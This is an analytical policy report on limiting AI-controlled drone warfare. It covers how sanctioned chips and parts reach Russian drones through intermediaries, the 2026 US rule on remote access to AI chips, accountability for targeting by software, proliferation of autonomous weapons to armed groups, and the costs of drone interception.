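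AI processors also reach Russia. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson dating from March 2025 in a Russian cruise missile. Nvidia said that it does not sell these computers in Russia and cannot trace each one after resale. Russia's V2U drone also contains civilian parts, including Sony sensors, according to DroneXL (2025). The Odessa Journal reported that the V2U's Jetson was part of a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203. A control on the chip alone would therefore miss it once another company had built it into a product.

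Most of the trade in sanctioned parts passes through intermediaries. Journalists found at least 672 shipments of sanctioned European-made parts to Russia between January 2024 and March 2025, according to UNIAN's *Російські "Герань-2" майже повністю складаються з іноземних деталей*. Most of the 178 companies that sent them were registered in China or Hong Kong. The journalists found no evidence that the manufacturers had exported the parts to Russia directly.

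Controls have still had some effect. UNITED24 Media compared two Geran-2 drones and found that Chinese parts had replaced some of the less important Western ones. CAR found a larger change in a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile, in which Russian companies had made 29 per cent of the parts dated 2021 but 90 per cent of those dated 2023. This is only one missile, but it suggests controls can also push a state to make its own parts, which would make later controls less effective.

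Russia was making 3,000 Geran-2 drones a month by the end of 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation*. Without the controls, it might have made more, or made them more cheaply. The controls have probably delayed some production, but they clearly have not stopped it.

Controls on communications parts could even encourage a state to make its drones more autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence recovered eight Lithuanian SIM cards from drones that Russia launched in 2025. These cards let a drone send video to its operators and receive route changes over a mobile network. Lithuania now requires identification from anyone buying a prepaid card and has disabled activation abroad. This makes the cards harder to misuse, but a drone that loses its link to an operator has a greater need for software that can choose a target.

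### Why small parts are hard to control

Governments have mostly identified the right parts. The G7 and the EU keep a list of 50 customs categories that exporters should watch especially closely, and less than 10 per cent of the parts in CAR's sample fell outside it. But countries that do not apply the list also make many of the items on it. Manufacturers produce simple electronics in huge quantities, often without serial numbers, and sell them through distributors who may not know the final buyer. A drone may have no military part except its explosive, which its user can add just before launch.

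The computers needed for a drone swarm are also easy to smuggle. If each drone needs one small $300 computer, the computers for 200 drones cost $60,000 and would fit in a few suitcases. A large data centre, by contrast, needs thousands of far more expensive processors, a building and a big power supply. Few companies design those processors, and governments can ask data centres to declare them. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

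Pressure may work better on distributors than on manufacturers. CAR traced hundreds of supply chains and found that many led back to the same few large distributors. Hayes proposes requiring exporters to get a licence for any part, even an unlisted one, that they have reason to suspect will go into a prohibited weapon. The rule could initially cover drone parts. It would give distributors a stronger reason to check their customers, but Hayes acknowledges that it would not apply to parts made outside the participating countries.

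Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's envoy for sanctions policy, told The Kyiv Independent that parts typically pass through three or four intermediaries. He wants governments to prosecute these intermediaries as well as sanction them, and to trace the payments as they trace drug money. Prosecution could deter more traders than sanctions do, because a trader can replace a blacklisted company with a new one but cannot so easily avoid prison. But prosecution depends on the country where the trader lives. Ukrainian prosecutors have sent other countries 28 requests for legal assistance in tracing suppliers.

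### The American rule on rented chips

US controls on AI processors once left a large gap. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew partly to serve these companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips covered by US export law needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give certain foreign companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. These companies are based in Macau or any of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or have a parent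 company there. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission before it starts providing such access.

The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is low for a company training a leading AI model but high for an army directing drones. At the earlier illustration's rate of 40 agents per processor, 750 chips would serve 30,000 agents, far more than the 200 in a swarm. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres that share work, so a company could apparently also stay below it by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected centres.

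The rule also does not cover the small computers aboard drones, or chips that China can make without American technology. If the supplier files a notice, it exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. The same processors could run military software, so somebody would have to check that the customer was using them only for recommendations.

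The rule may not survive in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, questions whether the Commerce Department has legal authority for all of it. The department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and Congress has not passed a bill that would clearly extend them. If the rule holds, it could delay the development of large models in the countries it covers. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured that delay, and it would do little against a swarm that runs on cheap hardware.

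### Who is responsible when software chose the target

If wreckage shows that a state broke a limit, other governments can impose sanctions. Kallenborn does not expect such punishment to deter all use of autonomous weapons, but thinks it might deter the worst cases.

Sanctions work best as a threat against a state that still has much to lose. Russia faced more than 16,000 restrictions by January 2024, according to a CSIS count that Hayes's report cites. A few more for an autonomous attack would do little to deter it. Governments would also have to apply the same rule to their friends. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were testing drones that select targets independently in Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). If Western governments punished Russia for such attacks but ignored Ukrainian ones, other states would see the rule as a way to target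 Russia.

Courts can punish individuals instead. Suppose one of the 200 drones in the valley destroys a bus full of villagers. If the officer had put civilian buses on the target list, a prosecutor could treat the attack much like any other deliberate attack on civilians. But if the software misidentified the bus as an armoured vehicle, and testing had shown no sign of the problem, the officer did not intend to hit civilians. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so a court might convict nobody.

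Holding someone higher up responsible is not simple either. International law can punish commanders for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but software cannot commit a crime. A programmer may have written the code years earlier without knowing where an army would use it. The case against a commander becomes stronger if the mistake recurs, because one who learns that the drones keep hitting buses and launches another 200 can no longer claim that the result was unexpected.

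The attack in Zaporizhzhia shows that prosecutors might not need to prove who chose the exact target. Russian operators sent the drone towards a petrol station and left only the exact point of impact to its software. If the station was a civilian object, the operators' decision to attack it could be the crime, whatever the software did. If it was a lawful target, a court would have to ask whether sending an experimental drone into a city was a reasonable precaution. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones on Zaporizhzhia since May, so commanders may already have known how the drones behaved.

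A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty, and can owe compensation. Holding the state responsible avoids the question of who is to blame for what software does, but an international court usually cannot hear a case against a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. The International Criminal Court can charge Russians for crimes in Ukraine without Russia's consent, but somebody has to arrest them. In 2024 it issued warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The warrants restrict where these men can travel, but Russia was still attacking energy facilities in late 2026.

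### Keeping autonomous weapons from armed groups

Governments that reject a treaty may still want to keep autonomous drones away from rebels, terrorists and criminals. The United States, Russia and Israel all opposed opening treaty negotiations in 2026, and all three have suffered attacks by armed groups. Each could refuse to sell autonomous drones to such groups without giving up any of its own.

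In *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?*, published in The National Interest, Kallenborn argued that the United States should consider supporting formal treaty talks if a ban on all autonomous weapons was not under consideration. The talks could then focus on the weapons that most threaten American security, such as large swarms that attack people. Kallenborn compares the risks of these swarms to those of weapons of mass destruction.

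The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 shows both the promise and the limits of such cooperation. Its members, including Russia and the United States, agree to restrict exports of missiles and large drones, and China has said it will follow the guidelines. However, the guidelines are not legally binding, and the strictest ones cover only systems that can carry 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres, which is far beyond what a small attack drone can do.

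States also arm groups that serve their interests. Iran supplies the Houthi movement in Yemen, and the two have used some of the same parts. Working with the manufacturer, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) traced a Japanese component in a Shahed drone that fell in Ukraine to a batch sent to Hong Kong in 2017. Parts from the same batch were in drones that attacked Saudi Arabia in 2019. A government that wants to use a group against a rival has little reason to keep better software from that group.

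Police can sometimes stop weapons sales. In 2021, Israel announced that it was investigating 20 suspects for building and trafficking loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack. But software is easier to pass on than a weapon, and Kallenborn urges designers to consider how easily someone could extract the AI from a captured weapon. If an armed group found an unexploded drone with an unencrypted computer, like those from Zaporizhzhia, it might copy the targeting program. A group with some programming skill could write a simple one itself. Export controls can delay the spread of advanced swarms to armed groups, but they probably cannot keep crude autonomous weapons from them.

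### What it costs to shoot down a drone

Air defence works the same way whether or not the attacker has accepted a limit. The defender can shoot down a drone without first proving that software chose its target. A state that limits its own autonomous weapons could therefore tolerate some cheating by others, provided it could afford the defences.

Cheap interceptor drones have made this more realistic. A Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000, while a Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026). Patriots are also scarce. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced type in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. The table's newer interceptors include two classes that Ukraine is still developing or introducing, with prices from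 Delo.ua, a Ukrainian business site.

| Interceptor | Price of one | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | More than $3 million | Scarce, and needed against ballistic missiles |
| NASAMS missile | About $1 million | Costs far more than the drone it destroys |
| Ordinary interceptor drone | $2,500 to $5,000 | Too slow for most jet-powered drones |
| Jet-powered interceptor drone | Less than $10,000 | New, with little published evidence of its success |
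| Small anti-aircraft missile | Up to $20,000 | Still in development |

The price of one interceptor understates the cost of a successful interception, because some interceptors miss. In February 2026, Ukrainian interceptor drones flew about 6,300 missions and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or roughly one for every four missions. At $4,000 each, the interceptors would cost about $17,000 per drone destroyed if none returned, which is half the price of a Shahed. This estimate excludes the cost of radars, communications and crews.

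Russia responded with jet-powered drones. *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (Moskalenko, 2026) reports that these can fly at more than 800 kilometres an hour, four times as fast as the older ones. Ukraine's ordinary interceptors could not catch them.

Ukraine has since caught up to some extent. It stopped about 55 per cent of the jet drones in September. By 6 December it was stopping at least 80 per cent, compared with 95 to 100 per cent of the older drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). But Russia also launched more jet drones, so the number getting through hardly fell. It was roughly 290 a week in September and 255 in the last full week of November, when Ukraine destroyed 871 of 1,126, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian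 drones*.

If 200 jet drones attacked a city and the defenders stopped 80 per cent, 40 would get through. Delo.ua's *Збиття реактивних "Шахедів" може обходитися Україні майже в $1 млрд на рік* estimates that 32,000 interceptions of such drones in 2027 would cost $640 million to $960 million in munitions alone. The lower figure assumes two $10,000 interceptors for each drone destroyed. A rich country, or one with rich allies, could afford this, but many states that support a treaty could not. Defence also helps soldiers at the front less, because a small attack drone there may cost less than the interceptor sent after it.

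### Whether fast defence needs autonomy

Defending against faster drones gives armies a reason to remove people from the decision to fire. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes three minutes to cover ten kilometres, but one flying at 800 takes 45 seconds. Radar can guide a Ukrainian interceptor to the right area, but the interceptor's operator must then find the target on camera, which is much harder in fog or low cloud. Ukraine is developing a "drone wall" in which a few operators would manage many interceptors, UNITED24 Media reports. Andrii Lavrenovych, an adviser to the interceptor maker General Cherry, considers more automation inevitable, according to The Independent's *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful*.

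This objection is weaker if the defence automates the chase but has a person confirm the target, or if the rules allow automatic fire only against uncrewed aircraft, as in the defensive exception discussed earlier. The attacker can still shorten the time for confirmation by building faster drones. A state that observes the limits may then have to choose between letting more drones through and trusting its software to recognise them.

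The United States is already trying to approve its counter-drone systems faster. In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth told officials to treat delays on counter-drone requests as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). ExecutiveGov reports that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons. But ten days is little time to judge whether an automatic interceptor could mistake a light aircraft for a drone, and a reviewer who asks for more time now has to justify it.
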